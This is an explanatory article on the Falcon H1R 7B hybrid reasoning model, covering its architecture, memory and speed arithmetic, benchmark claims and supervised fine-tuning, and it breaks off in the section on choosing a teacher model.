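# Falcon H1R 7B, the open hybrid reasoning model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute

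## The release and the basics of reasoning models

Falcon H1R 7B is a language model that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-funded research institute in Abu Dhabi, released on January 5, 2026. It is a reasoning model, which means TII trained it to write out a long line of reasoning before it answers. It has 7.59 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). Each layer combines attention, the core operation of the Transformer design behind most language models, with Mamba, a newer method that compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state.

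TII was founded in 2020. It describes itself as the applied research pillar of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. TII's other centres work on subjects such as cryptography, quantum computing and robotics. The council's secretary general, Faisal al Bannai, also advises the president of the United Arab Emirates, and TII presents the Falcon models as national achievements as much as research results.

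TII's launch post, *Introducing Falcon H1R 7B*, lists a full checkpoint (the complete file of trained parameters) and a compressed version in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. TII also put a chat demo online and published a technical report, *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training and tests and is the source of most of what outsiders know about the model's internals. The model has open weights, so anyone can download the files from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, though TII's own licence governs their use. The model has 7.59 billion parameters, which TII's *Falcon-H1R* page on that site rounds up to "8B", although the model's name uses 7B.

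A second compressed version came out in February 2026, in an announcement TII dates to the 16th. A user on Hugging Face had asked for a version in FP8, a format that uses 8 bits for each number instead of the original's 16, and TII promised it within days. Working with the chipmaker NVIDIA, TII cut the memory for the parameters from 14.2 to 7.9 gigabytes, and accuracy fell by one percentage point or less on the three benchmarks it reran with single attempts. Each parameter is a stored number, so the original's 7.59 billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 15.2 billion bytes, or 14.1 gigabytes in the binary units common in computing, which is close to the 14.2 TII reported.

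### The Falcon line

TII has changed the architecture of its Falcon models twice in three years. The first Falcon models, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters, came out in 2023 and were Transformers. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) report training the 40B model on 1 trillion tokens and the 180B model on 3.5 trillion, using up to 4,096 GPUs. Tokens are the words or pieces of words in which a model reads and writes. The team avoided state-space models, the family that includes Mamba, because most such designs were still unproven at scale. A year later, in *Falcon Mamba*, Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) presented a 7B state-space model without attention, trained on 5.8 trillion tokens, and argued that a pure Mamba design could equal or beat both Transformers and mixtures of the two. TII then adopted a mixture for Falcon-H1, which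 it launched in May 2025 in six sizes from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. In *Falcon-H1*, Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2025) describe a design that runs attention and Mamba side by side and accepts texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

Falcon H1R 7B starts from Falcon-H1-7B-Base, a member of the Falcon-H1 family. A base model has learned to continue text from a large general collection, but its developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. TII published a base model and an "instruct" version with that extra training for each size of Falcon-H1, and noted at the time that it had trained the family "without reasoning-specific fine-tuning". To make H1R, Chaabane and colleagues trained the base model further in two stages, first on worked solutions for it to imitate and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own attempts. The architecture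 was already seven months old, so almost all the new work in H1R is in the training.

On the same day, TII also released three models for Arabic, which it announced in *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026). *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced the most recent model in the line, for the Emirati dialect, in October.

### Traces, benchmarks and pass@1

A language model produces text one token at a time. It takes in everything written so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software around it then picks one of the likely tokens, partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because of this randomness, the same question can get a different answer each time.

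A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, a model that answers at once has to get the number right in its first token or two. A reasoning model might first note that there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, add them to get 53, notice that the six multiples of 15 have been counted twice, and subtract 6 to get 47. Because every intermediate result is now part of the text, the model can use it in computing later tokens, and it can also go back and correct a mistake. One complete attempt, reasoning and answer together, is a trace. In both reinforcement learning and testing, Chaabane and colleagues gave Falcon H1R a standing instruction to put its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker and to write the answer after them.

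The counting problem needs perhaps a hundred tokens, but competition problems need far more. During reinforcement learning, the model's responses settled at an average of about 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 words per problem by the usual rule of thumb for English of three words to four tokens.

Developers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with a standard scoring method. A typical one for mathematics is AIME25, which takes its problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. Other benchmarks in TII's set cover programming, graduate-level science questions and following detailed instructions. The Decoder's *Abu Dhabi's TII claims its Falcon H1R 7B reasoning model matches rivals*, a news report on the release, cautions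 that benchmark scores track real-world performance only loosely, especially for smaller models.

The standard score is pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct. Since attempts vary, testers usually run the model several times on each problem and average the results. Suppose a model tries the counting problem 16 times. Twelve traces end in the correct answer, 47, and four end in 53 because they don't correct for double counting. Its pass@1 on that problem is 12/16, or 75 percent. If it solves a second, harder problem in four of 16 attempts, its score on this two-problem benchmark is the average of 75 and 25, which is 50 percent.

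Other ways of scoring the same 32 traces give different results. If the tester uses voting, which counts only the most common answer to each problem, the model gets full credit for the first problem. It also gets full credit for the second if no single wrong answer appears more than three times among the twelve. If one correct answer in 16 attempts is enough, the model gets credit for both problems. For some benchmarks, TII publishes both pass@1 and voted scores for Falcon H1R. The voted scores are mostly higher, so a comparison with another model makes sense only if both scores are of the same kind.

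Chaabane and colleagues calculated the pass@1 scores from 16 attempts per problem on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and two other benchmarks of contest-level mathematics, five on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, three on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and one on several others. They allowed up to 65,536 tokens for each attempt on the contest problems. Making 16 attempts removes much of the random variation in the result for each problem, but a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each still accounts for 3.3 points of the score.

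### Why the cost of each token matters

A model of this type uses all its parameters to generate each token, with roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, which comes to about 15 billion operations per token for Falcon H1R. A reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens therefore takes at least 67 times as much computation as a conventional reply of 300 tokens. In a pure Transformer, the computation per token also increases as the trace grows, because attention compares each new token with every earlier one.

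The computation needed for an answer is therefore the number of tokens multiplied by the computation per token, and developers can reduce either. A smaller model reduces the computation per token. A 32B model that, like Falcon H1R, uses all its parameters on every token does about four times as much arithmetic per token, so it would have to solve the problem in about a quarter as many tokens to match Falcon H1R's total.

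Long reasoning traces also take time to generate. Engineers measure serving speed as throughput, the total tokens a GPU generates per second across all the requests it handles at once. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026), which carries a long version of the press release, gives a throughput of up to 1,500 tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests. At that rate, each request generates about 23 tokens per second, and a batch of 64 traces of 20,000 tokens each takes about 14 minutes.

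Computation increases further when users ask for many traces per problem and combine the answers. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation when answering to get a better answer, and it is the main use TII had in mind for this model. TII's experiments allow 512 traces per problem. At 20,000 tokens each, that would be more than 10 million tokens for one question if every trace ran to its end, so TII pairs the model with a method that stops unpromising traces early.

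### TII's claims

The central claim stands in the abstract of the technical report. Chaabane and colleagues describe Falcon H1R as "consistently matching or outperforming SOTA reasoning models that are 2× to 7× larger" across a variety of benchmarks that demand reasoning ("SOTA" stands for state of the art). Later in the report they name the larger models they have in mind:

| Model | Developer | Parameters in the name | Ratio to 7 billion |
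|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | Microsoft | 14 billion | 2.0 |
| Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker | ServiceNow | 15 billion | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 20 billion | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 32 billion | 4.6 |
| Nemotron-H-47B-Reasoning | NVIDIA | 47 billion | 6.7 |

The "2× to 7×" range comes from the rounded sizes in the models' names. With Falcon H1R's actual 7.59 billion parameters, it is about 1.8× to 6.2×, which hardly changes the claim.

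The word "consistently", which TII repeats in the launch post, matters more. TII is more careful in the press release, where it says the model "challenges and, in many cases, outperforms" larger open models, including those from Microsoft, Alibaba and NVIDIA. A model could fit that description while losing to a larger rival on a good number of benchmarks, but "consistently" leaves much less room for such losses. The Decoder, by contrast, shortened the claim in its headline to rivals "seven times its size", which describes only the NVIDIA model, and only with rounding up.

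Chaabane and colleagues also claim three advantages for the model, which they call the "3D limits" of reasoning efficiency: it is more accurate than its competitors, needs fewer tokens to reach an answer, and generates those tokens faster. If all three hold at once, the savings multiply, because the total cost is the number of tokens times the cost per token. The chart that introduces these advantages shows results with up to 512 traces per problem and early stopping. It gives no direct evidence of how many tokens a user pays for when asking a question once and reading the single answer.

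Najwa Aaraj, the chief executive of TII, said that the model "achieves near-perfect scores on elite benchmarks" while using exceptionally little memory and energy. Al Bannai said it reflected the UAE's commitment to "open and responsible AI", and connected it with economic growth and long-term technological resilience. Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at the institute's AI centre and a co-author of the report, credited "world-class research and engineering". The Malaysian news agency Bernama's version of the announcement, *TII Launches Falcon Reasoning* (2026), has "Best 7B AI Model Globally" in its headline. TII's product page, *Advanced Reasoning at 7B Scale*, presents the model as proof that advanced reasoning "no longer requires large model sizes".

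## How attention and Mamba are combined, and the effect on memory and speed

Attention stores a separate record of every earlier token and searches them all for each new token, while Mamba only updates a running summary. TII credits the combination for Falcon H1R's speed and low memory use. The model does use less memory than a comparable Transformer, but the saving comes from a feature of its attention component that a pure Transformer could also have.

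### Attention and the KV cache

Inside the model, each token takes the form of a vector, a list of 3,072 numbers that the layers revise one after another. An attention layer multiplies the current token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The query works like a search term, and the keys work like labels on the tokens. The layer scores every key against the query by taking their dot product (multiply matching entries, then add up the results) and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Its output is the average of the tokens' values under those weights:

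oₜ = Σₛ wₜₛ vₛ, with wₜₛ proportional to exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

Here t is the position of the current token, s runs over all positions up to t, and d is the length of a key, 128 in Falcon H1R. Because of the exponential, a key that matches the query much better than the others gets nearly all the weight. Suppose the model finds early in a trace that a count is 47 and has to use that number again 15,000 tokens later. Attention can retrieve it almost unchanged, however much text lies in between.

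A token's key and value do not change after the layer computes them, so the software that runs the model stores them for reuse in what is called the KV cache. This avoids a great deal of repeated computation, but the cache grows by the same amount with every token, and the GPU has to read all of it to produce the next one. On long traces, reading the cache can take more time than reading the model's parameters.

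An attention layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. In the original Transformer, each head used its own learned matrices to compute its queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Since only keys and values are cached, the size of the cache depends on the number of key-value heads, not query heads. Falcon H1R has 12 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer, so six query heads share each set of keys and values.

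### The Mamba-2 state

The other half of each layer is Mamba-2, the second version of the Mamba design. It handles a token's information in many parallel channels, and each channel has a state, a list of 256 numbers that stands in for everything earlier in the text. In slightly simplified notation, the update that Zuo and colleagues give in the Falcon-H1 paper is:

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ + D xₜ

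The layer multiplies the state h by a factor a, which lies between 0 and 1, then adds the input x times a vector B, which determines where in the state's 256 numbers the input goes. The output y is the dot product of the updated state with another vector, C, plus the input times a constant D.

The step size Δ controls both writing and forgetting, because a = exp(−cΔ) for a learned positive constant c. When Δ is close to zero, a is close to 1 and the token barely changes the state. When Δ is large, the old content fades and the new token dominates. The layer computes B, C and Δ from each token, so a filler word can leave the state almost unchanged while a number has a large effect on it. Older state-space models used the same values for every token, so they could not select in this way.

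The state takes up the same amount of memory after 100,000 tokens as after 100, and each new token requires the same amount of work. However, the state keeps old information only in compressed form. If a were 0.999 at every step, a token's contribution would fall to 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and to almost nothing after 20,000, the length of a typical Falcon H1R trace. At 0.9999, about 14 percent would remain after 20,000. A layer can keep a close to 1 to preserve important information, but every later write still goes into the same 256 numbers, and the layer cannot go back to an individual token as attention can.

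Tests of recall show how much this matters. At the Allen Institute for AI, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, ran a set of open base models through RULER, a standard benchmark for long texts:

| Text length in tokens | Falcon Mamba 7B (no attention) | Falcon-H1-7B (hybrid) | Olmo 3 7B (Transformer) | Qwen3-8B (Transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 68.2 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
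| 8K | 49.0 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 94.1 |
| 16K | 23.8 | 89.7 | 84.1 | 93.5 |
| 32K | 4.7 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 90.1 |
| 64K | 0.0 | 77.2 | 67.8 | not run |

As the text gets longer, the scores of Falcon Mamba, TII's pure Mamba model, fall sharply, while those of the hybrid that became the base of Falcon H1R drop far less. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of attention, because Falcon Mamba uses the first version of Mamba and was trained on half as many tokens. Qwen3-8B, a Transformer from Alibaba, scores higher than the hybrid at every length where both have a score.

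Zuo and colleagues found a similar weakness in the largest Falcon-H1. On recall tasks, the 34B model scored 97.5 at 32,000 tokens but 56.6 at 131,000, where Qwen3-32B scored 86.1. They attribute the drop to the training data mix, not the architecture. That may be right, since Qwen2.5-72B, a pure Transformer, fell further, to 38.8. But the 34B model had the best score of the four models at 131,000 tokens on questions that require using retrieved documents, so the weakness is limited to some kinds of long-text tasks.

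### One token's path through a block

Chaabane and colleagues give this specification for Falcon H1R, which is the same as that of its base model:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 44 |
| Width (numbers per token vector) | 3,072 |
| Attention heads | 12 query, 2 key-value |
| Mamba heads | 24 |
| Head size, both kinds | 128 |
| Mamba state size | 256 |
| Vocabulary | 130,048 tokens |
| Maximum context | 256K tokens |

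The Falcon-H1 code in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, shows how each layer works. The model looks up a vector of 3,072 numbers for the current token, such as a digit in a calculation. The first layer rescales this vector to a standard size and passes the result to both the attention and Mamba branches.

For each token, the attention branch computes 12 queries, two keys and two values, each 128 numbers long, and caches the keys and values. It compares each query with the cached keys to determine how much weight to give each cached value, then adds up the weighted values. The 12 results contain 1,536 numbers in total, which a learned matrix converts back into a vector of 3,072.

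Meanwhile, the Mamba branch computes x, B, C, Δ and a gate. A small filter blends x, B and C with those of the three preceding tokens. The branch then updates its states in 24 heads of 128 channels each, 3,072 channels in all. It multiplies the output by the gate, normalises it and converts it into another vector of width 3,072.

The block multiplies each of the two branch outputs by a fixed multiplier and adds them to its input vector. The sum goes through a second rescaling and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and the block adds the result to the original sum. After 44 blocks, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for each of the 130,048 tokens in the vocabulary.

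Zuo and colleagues instead describe the block as joining the attention and Mamba outputs end to end before a final projection. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, because multiplying a joined vector by one large matrix gives the same result as multiplying its two parts by two smaller matrices and adding the results. This design allows the branches to differ in size, whereas Hymba, an earlier parallel hybrid, averaged the two outputs and so needed equal widths.

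TII kept attention small. The matrix shapes in the Falcon-H1 paper imply that attention has about 11 million of the roughly 154 million parameters in each block, or 7 percent. Mamba has about 30 million (19 percent), and the feed-forward network has the other 113 million or so.

Most other hybrids instead alternate attention layers with layers of Mamba or a similar method. *Olmo Hybrid* has three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a relative of Mamba with a different update rule, for each attention layer. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model, has the same ratio, with 18 linear-attention layers and six full-attention layers, according to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026). NVIDIA's Nemotron-H 8B uses attention in only 8 percent of its layers. These models can look up earlier tokens exactly only in their attention layers, whereas Falcon-H1 can do so in every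 block.

Running attention and Mamba in parallel does not necessarily take less memory than alternating them, because Falcon H1R keeps a KV cache in all 44 layers, while an alternating model keeps one only in its attention layers. Falcon H1R has two key-value heads per layer, so it caches keys and values for 44 × 2 = 88 heads. A 44-layer model with attention in every fourth layer and eight key-value heads in each of those layers would cache the same number, 11 × 8 = 88.

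### How TII chose the proportions

Zuo and colleagues chose the design by training small trial models of 300 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The main experiment used a 1.2-billion-parameter model with 60 layers, trained on 70 billion tokens. They divided the model's internal channels into eight equal shares and tested all 21 ways of splitting them among Mamba, attention and the feed-forward network, with at least one share for each. They compared the results by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Giving attention more shares clearly raised the loss. Moving shares between Mamba and the feed-forward network made much less difference.

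TII also compared three ways of arranging attention, Mamba and the feed-forward network: all three in parallel, all three in sequence, or attention and Mamba in parallel followed by the feed-forward network. The last arrangement performed best, with a 2:1:5 split between Mamba, attention and feed-forward, and TII used roughly that split for the whole family. The best share for Mamba shrank from three eighths to one eighth as the arrangement became more sequential, and the team says it can't explain why.

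This is decent evidence for a small attention branch, though one eighth was the smallest share tested, so the optimum could be lower. Training loss is also an average over all tokens, few of which depend on recalling an exact detail from thousands of tokens back, so a design that is slightly worse at such recall could still have a lower training loss. The experiment also varied the number of query heads while keeping the number of key-value heads fixed, so it doesn't show whether two key-value heads are enough.

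In a second set of experiments, TII varied the size of the Mamba state. Models with larger states predicted text better but trained more slowly, and training was most efficient at a state size of about 16. These experiments used texts of only 2,048 tokens, and TII chose a size of 256 because the team reasoned that longer texts need more room to store earlier text. In its May 2025 post on Falcon-H1, TII calls the resulting loss of efficiency mild.

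In trials with models of 1.5 billion parameters, those with more and narrower layers did consistently better, up to the deepest at 87 layers. But the deepest model was 25 to 30 percent slower to train than the shallowest, and inference slowed by a similar margin. The 7B model has 44 layers, a compromise between quality and speed.

The 256K context depends on another unusual choice, a very high base frequency for encoding token positions. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so most models use RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The base frequency determines how slowly the slowest rotations turn. TII began training the 7B and 34B models with the standard value of 10,000 and texts of 8,192 tokens. When it doubled the text length, benchmark scores fell and it reversed the change. Raising the base to a million fixed the problem,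 and TII eventually settled on 100 billion. At that value, many of the rotations barely move within the training texts, which leaves room for much longer texts without further adjustment. Zuo and colleagues at TII suspect that such an extreme value works because the Mamba branch already tracks nearby word order, but they leave open whether it would also suit pure Transformers.

### How much memory a trace needs

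The memory for the KV cache follows directly from the specification. Each token adds one key and one value for each key-value head in each layer. At 16-bit precision, where every number takes two bytes, Falcon H1R needs

2 × 2 heads × 128 numbers × 44 layers × 2 bytes = 45,056 bytes, or 44 KiB per token.

At 32,768 tokens, the attention cache takes up 1.375 GiB. The Mamba states hold 24 × 128 × 256 numbers in each layer, which at 16 bits each comes to 66 MiB across all 44 layers, regardless of text length. The filter that blends neighbouring tokens adds less than 1 MiB. vLLM has a separate precision setting for the Mamba states, and storing them in 32 bits would double their memory use to 132 MiB, which is still small compared with the attention cache for a long trace.

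Qwen3-8B is the natural comparison because TII uses it in its speed tests. Alibaba lists 36 layers and eight key-value heads of size 128 for the model. The same calculation gives a key-value cache of 144 KiB per token, or 4.5 GiB at 32,768 tokens.

| Tokens in the trace | Falcon H1R 7B, cache and states | Qwen3-8B, cache | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.24 GiB | 0.56 GiB | 2.4 |
| 32,768 | 1.44 GiB | 4.5 GiB | 3.1 |
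| 65,536 | 2.81 GiB | 9.0 GiB | 3.2 |
| 131,072 | 5.56 GiB | 18.0 GiB | 3.2 |

Falcon H1R's memory use grows substantially with context length. The Mamba states take up as much memory as the attention cache for 1,536 tokens, and in longer contexts the cache is larger. At the full 256K context, the cache reaches 11 GiB for a single trace, not much less than the model's parameters occupy.

The table also shows that the saving comes from using fewer key-value heads. Falcon H1R has a quarter as many per layer as Qwen3-8B, which cuts the cache by a factor of four, but its extra layers offset part of that saving and Mamba itself adds a little memory. With two key-value heads per layer, Qwen3-8B would need 36 KiB per token, less than Falcon H1R.

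The Mamba branch may be what makes attention with only two key-value heads workable, since it could plausibly make up for accuracy that a Transformer with so few might lose. The RULER scores for Falcon-H1-7B fit this explanation, but testing it would take a Transformer with two key-value heads and the same training data, and TII has not published such a comparison.

Mamba reduces the amount of arithmetic. Falcon H1R has 528 query heads across its layers, compared with 1,152 in Qwen3-8B. With 32,768 tokens in the cache, comparing queries with keys and averaging the values takes about 9 billion operations per new token in Falcon H1R and 19 billion in Qwen3-8B. Each model also needs roughly 15 or 16 billion operations per new token for its parameters.

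### The speed tests

Chaabane and colleagues measured the throughput of Falcon H1R and Qwen3-8B in vLLM on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with batches of 2 to 128 simultaneous requests. They averaged the results of two workloads, one with a 512-token prompt and 32K tokens of output, and the other with an 8K-token prompt and 16K tokens of output. Falcon H1R produced 20 to 100 percent more tokens per second than Qwen3-8B, with the clearest advantage for long outputs and larger batches.

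According to TII's launch post, Falcon H1R generated about 1,000 tokens per second per GPU at batch 32 and about 1,500 at batch 64 with the short prompt, nearly double the rate of Qwen3-8B. With the longer prompt, it reached about 1,800, while Qwen3-8B stayed below 900.

These rates are per GPU, and the technical report's test at batch 64 used four GPUs. The matching workloads suggest that the figures in the post come from the same runs. If so, the total was about 6,000 tokens per second. If the four GPUs shared the 64 requests, each request ran at about 94 tokens per second, and a batch of 20,000-token traces would take about three and a half minutes. The press release does not give the number of GPUs, and the 14-minute estimate holds only if 1,500 tokens per second is the total for all 64 requests. One H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory, could not hold 64 full traces of 32K tokens, because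 their caches and states would need about 92 GiB.

A rough estimate of memory traffic accounts for most of the measured advantage. At each generation step, a GPU reads the parameters once for the whole batch, plus each request's cache. Halfway through a 32K output, Qwen3-8B would read about 27 percent more data than Falcon H1R at batch 2 and about twice as much at batch 64. The estimate leaves out arithmetic and communication between GPUs, so its close agreement with TII's range is partly luck, but it explains why the advantage grows with batch size. It also implies that a Transformer with two key-value heads would get most of the same benefit.

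The cache must also fit in GPU memory. At batch 128, full traces of 32,768 tokens would need 576 GiB of cache for Qwen3-8B and 184 GiB for Falcon H1R. Four H100s have about 298 GiB in total. Unless TII used more GPUs for Qwen3-8B than it reports, some requests to that model would have had to wait for others to finish.

For batches of 32 and above, Chaabane and colleagues split one copy of Qwen3-8B across four GPUs but ran two copies of Falcon H1R, each on two GPUs. They say they chose the fastest set-up for each model, which is a reasonable way to compare the speeds a user could get. A likely reason is that Falcon H1R's two key-value heads divide evenly between two GPUs but not among four. Still, the result depends on how thoroughly they searched for the best settings for Qwen3-8B, and they do not publish the alternatives they tried.

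The speed test also compares Falcon H1R only with Qwen3-8B. Because Qwen3-8B has a fairly large cache for its size, a comparison with a model that has fewer key-value heads, or with another hybrid, would be more informative about Falcon H1R's architecture. The test includes none of the larger models that TII says Falcon H1R matches in accuracy.

TII says in its launch post that Falcon H1R outperforms Qwen3-8B "across the board", but in the technical report Chaabane and colleagues limit the claim to "medium to large output reasoning lengths (16K-32K) and higher batch sizes". Neither tested workload has a short output, so the tests don't show how the models compare on ordinary chat replies of a few hundred tokens.

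TII's earlier tests suggest that the hybrid design's speed advantage depends on text length. Zuo and colleagues compared Falcon-H1-34B with Qwen2.5-32B, a Transformer, on two H100s at batch size 32. The Transformer was slightly faster on short texts, but the hybrid overtook it as texts grew longer, and at 262K tokens, the longest setting, it processed input up to four times as fast and generated output up to eight times as fast. They attribute the hybrid's slower speed on short texts to software, since engineers have spent years optimising attention and much less time on state-space models. Merrill and colleagues also report that finding a stable configuration for their own hybrid in vLLM required care with settings and implementation details.

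Falcon H1R's tests go up to 32K output tokens and show at most a twofold speedup, so they don't support applying the eightfold figure to this model. Within that range, the speedup suits TII's intended use, sampling many long traces at once. Someone who runs the model on one computer and asks one question at a time will see a much smaller speedup.

### Whether hybrids reason as well as Transformers

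Falcon H1R's scores cannot show whether the faster hybrid architecture makes its answers worse, because competing models also differ in training data. The best controlled evidence comes from Merrill and colleagues, who trained a 7B hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3 7B, a Transformer with nearly the same size and training. The hybrid reached the Transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer tokens. After further training on selected data, it scored higher in every main category, including mathematics (61.2 to 59.8) and code (32.9 to 32.1). On extra tests that the team had held out, it scored higher on two and slightly lower on one programming test and one mathematics test.

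The largest gain was on long texts. At 64K tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 on RULER against 70.9 for Olmo 3, but part of that gap came from a different method of extending the context. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the architecture accounts for about 6 of the 14 points. Olmo 3 is also a Transformer in which three quarters of the layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. The hybrid replaced those layers and kept the ones with full attention, so a Transformer with full attention in every layer would have been a stronger baseline on long texts.

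These results apply only partly to Falcon H1R, because the Olmo hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet instead of Mamba-2. Merrill and colleagues tested both in smaller models, measuring error in bits per byte of text (lower is better). Mamba-2 hybrids beat the Transformer at six sizes from 60 to 760 million parameters, but did worse at 1 billion, with an error of 0.698 against the Transformer's 0.682. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid did best at that size, with 0.669. A single reversal at the largest size is weak evidence of a trend, and they tested only alternating layers, so a parallel design like TII's might behave differently.

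The theoretical argument applies even less well to Falcon H1R. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet can solve some formal problems that neither part can solve alone, including a form of code evaluation. Much of this argument depends on state tracking, which means following something that changes step by step, such as the value of a variable while a program runs. Transformers are known to be weak at this. The version of Gated DeltaNet in the Olmo hybrid overcomes that weakness, but Merrill and colleagues say Mamba does not. However, a reasoning model can get around the problem by writing intermediate values into its trace.

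*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) reports that hybrids trained in the ordinary way outperformed both pure Transformers and pure state-space models, including on inputs longer than those in training. The experiments were based on tasks chosen to bring out theoretical differences between the architectures, so the results are more about what hybrids can learn than about how much that helps with competition mathematics.

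Li (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, ran Olmo 3, a Transformer, and the Olmo hybrid on identical texts and compared their errors token by token. The hybrid did better on synthetic tasks that require tracking entities or remembering what a pronoun refers to. The Transformer did better at choosing the right closing bracket, and the hybrid had almost no advantage on repeated phrases. Mathematical traces involve a lot of both kinds of work, so a hybrid should be good at following a quantity through a derivation, and attention should help with copying an earlier expression exactly, with its brackets in order.

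Only one of these studies combines attention with Mamba-2 for reasoning, and it does so at a much smaller scale. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) starts from a puzzle solver with about 7 million parameters, which writes no text and improves its answer by running the same small network repeatedly. Replacing its Transformer blocks with hybrid ones raised the share of ARC-AGI puzzles (abstract problems with coloured grids) that it solved in at least one of two attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy remained competitive, as did its results on Sudoku and mazes. Mamba-2 is therefore compatible with this sort of reasoning, though solving these puzzles is very different from writing a 20,000-token proof.

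The most relevant figures for Falcon H1R may be those of its base model, Falcon-H1-7B, before TII added any reasoning training. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, it scored 65.7 in mathematics and 45.3 in code, close behind Qwen3-8B at 67.2 and 46.2. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, three times as many as TII used. Merrill and colleagues warn against judging architectures by such gaps, since each developer chose its own data. Still, on these tests, the base model TII started from was about as strong in mathematics and code as a leading Transformer of similar size.

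## Supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions

TII began turning Falcon-H1-7B-Base into a reasoning model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples were complete reasoning traces written by another language model, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Chaabane and colleagues credit this stage with most of the gain in reasoning, which is very likely correct. The model scored 79.6 percent on AIME25 after SFT, and reinforcement learning added only 3.5 points, so SFT contributed the smaller share only if the base model had already scored above 76 percent.

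During SFT, the loss for each token of an example solution is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is about 0.1 at a probability of 90 percent and 2.3 at 10 percent. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss. Researchers call the model being trained the "student" and the model that wrote the solutions the "teacher".

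Chaabane and colleagues justify starting with SFT by citing research in which reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but the base models could solve as many problems or more when given enough attempts. If that holds generally, models have to learn new ways of solving problems from the solutions they imitate.

### Data and verification

TII drew the problems from various datasets that the technical report does not name and sorted them into four domains: mathematics, code (mainly Python and C++), science, and a mixed category. The mixed category covers instruction following, general chat, safety, and tool calling, in which a model uses external programs.

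For mathematics and science, Chaabane and colleagues preferred problems with a known correct answer. They checked mathematical solutions with Math-Verify, a program that compares final answers, and with a language model, since a fixed program can reject a correct answer written in an unusual form. A language model also judged solutions to problems with no known answer. They checked some factual questions against official websites. They removed examples with no reasoning or no final answer, mathematical solutions without a marked final answer, code with syntax errors or in the wrong language, and tool calls that did not produce reliable output.

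TII deliberately kept some wrong solutions to especially hard problems, as well as solutions it could hardly check, such as proofs of theorems. It wanted to expose the model to complex reasoning. In its trials, wrong solutions helped a little on the hardest problems and hardly at all on others, and in some cases they made the training signal noisier.

For this choice TII cites *OpenThoughts*, in which Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on training data for reasoning models. Most of the experiments measured the effect of one change by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 31,600 examples. None of the methods they tested for removing bad answers gave a significant improvement. With an earlier version of their dataset, removing answers that failed verification lowered the average score of a 7B model from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised that of a 32B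 model from 62.1 to 64.5. Removing proof problems lowered the 7B model's score from 41.9 to 39.4, though most of the loss was in code, which is odd for a change to the mathematics data.

At the 7B scale, these results suggest that TII could have skipped much of its checking without harm, perhaps because a trace with a wrong final answer still contains many sound steps. TII has not published a comparison between its data and an unfiltered version.

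When someone asks Falcon H1R a follow-up question, the software removes the reasoning from the model's earlier replies, because two or three long traces could otherwise take up much of the context. TII prepared its training conversations the same way, deleting the reasoning from every reply but the last and computing the loss only on that last reply. In tool-calling examples, the model may have to choose an action at any turn, so TII kept the reasoning in all turns and trained on all of them. This differs slightly from actual use, where the software removes earlier reasoning even when the model calls tools.

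### The choice of teacher

Students trained on solutions from several teachers scored lower than the student of the best single teacher, and their output had higher entropy, meaning that they spread their probabilities over more possible next tokens. TII had expected the mixture to make the data more varied and the student better at unfamiliar problems. Chaabane and colleagues suspect that the teachers' styles of reasoning conflicted. They give no scores for this comparison and do not name the best teacher. They report the result only for mixtures that spanned several domains, such as mathematics and code, although they also tried mixing teachers within a single domain.

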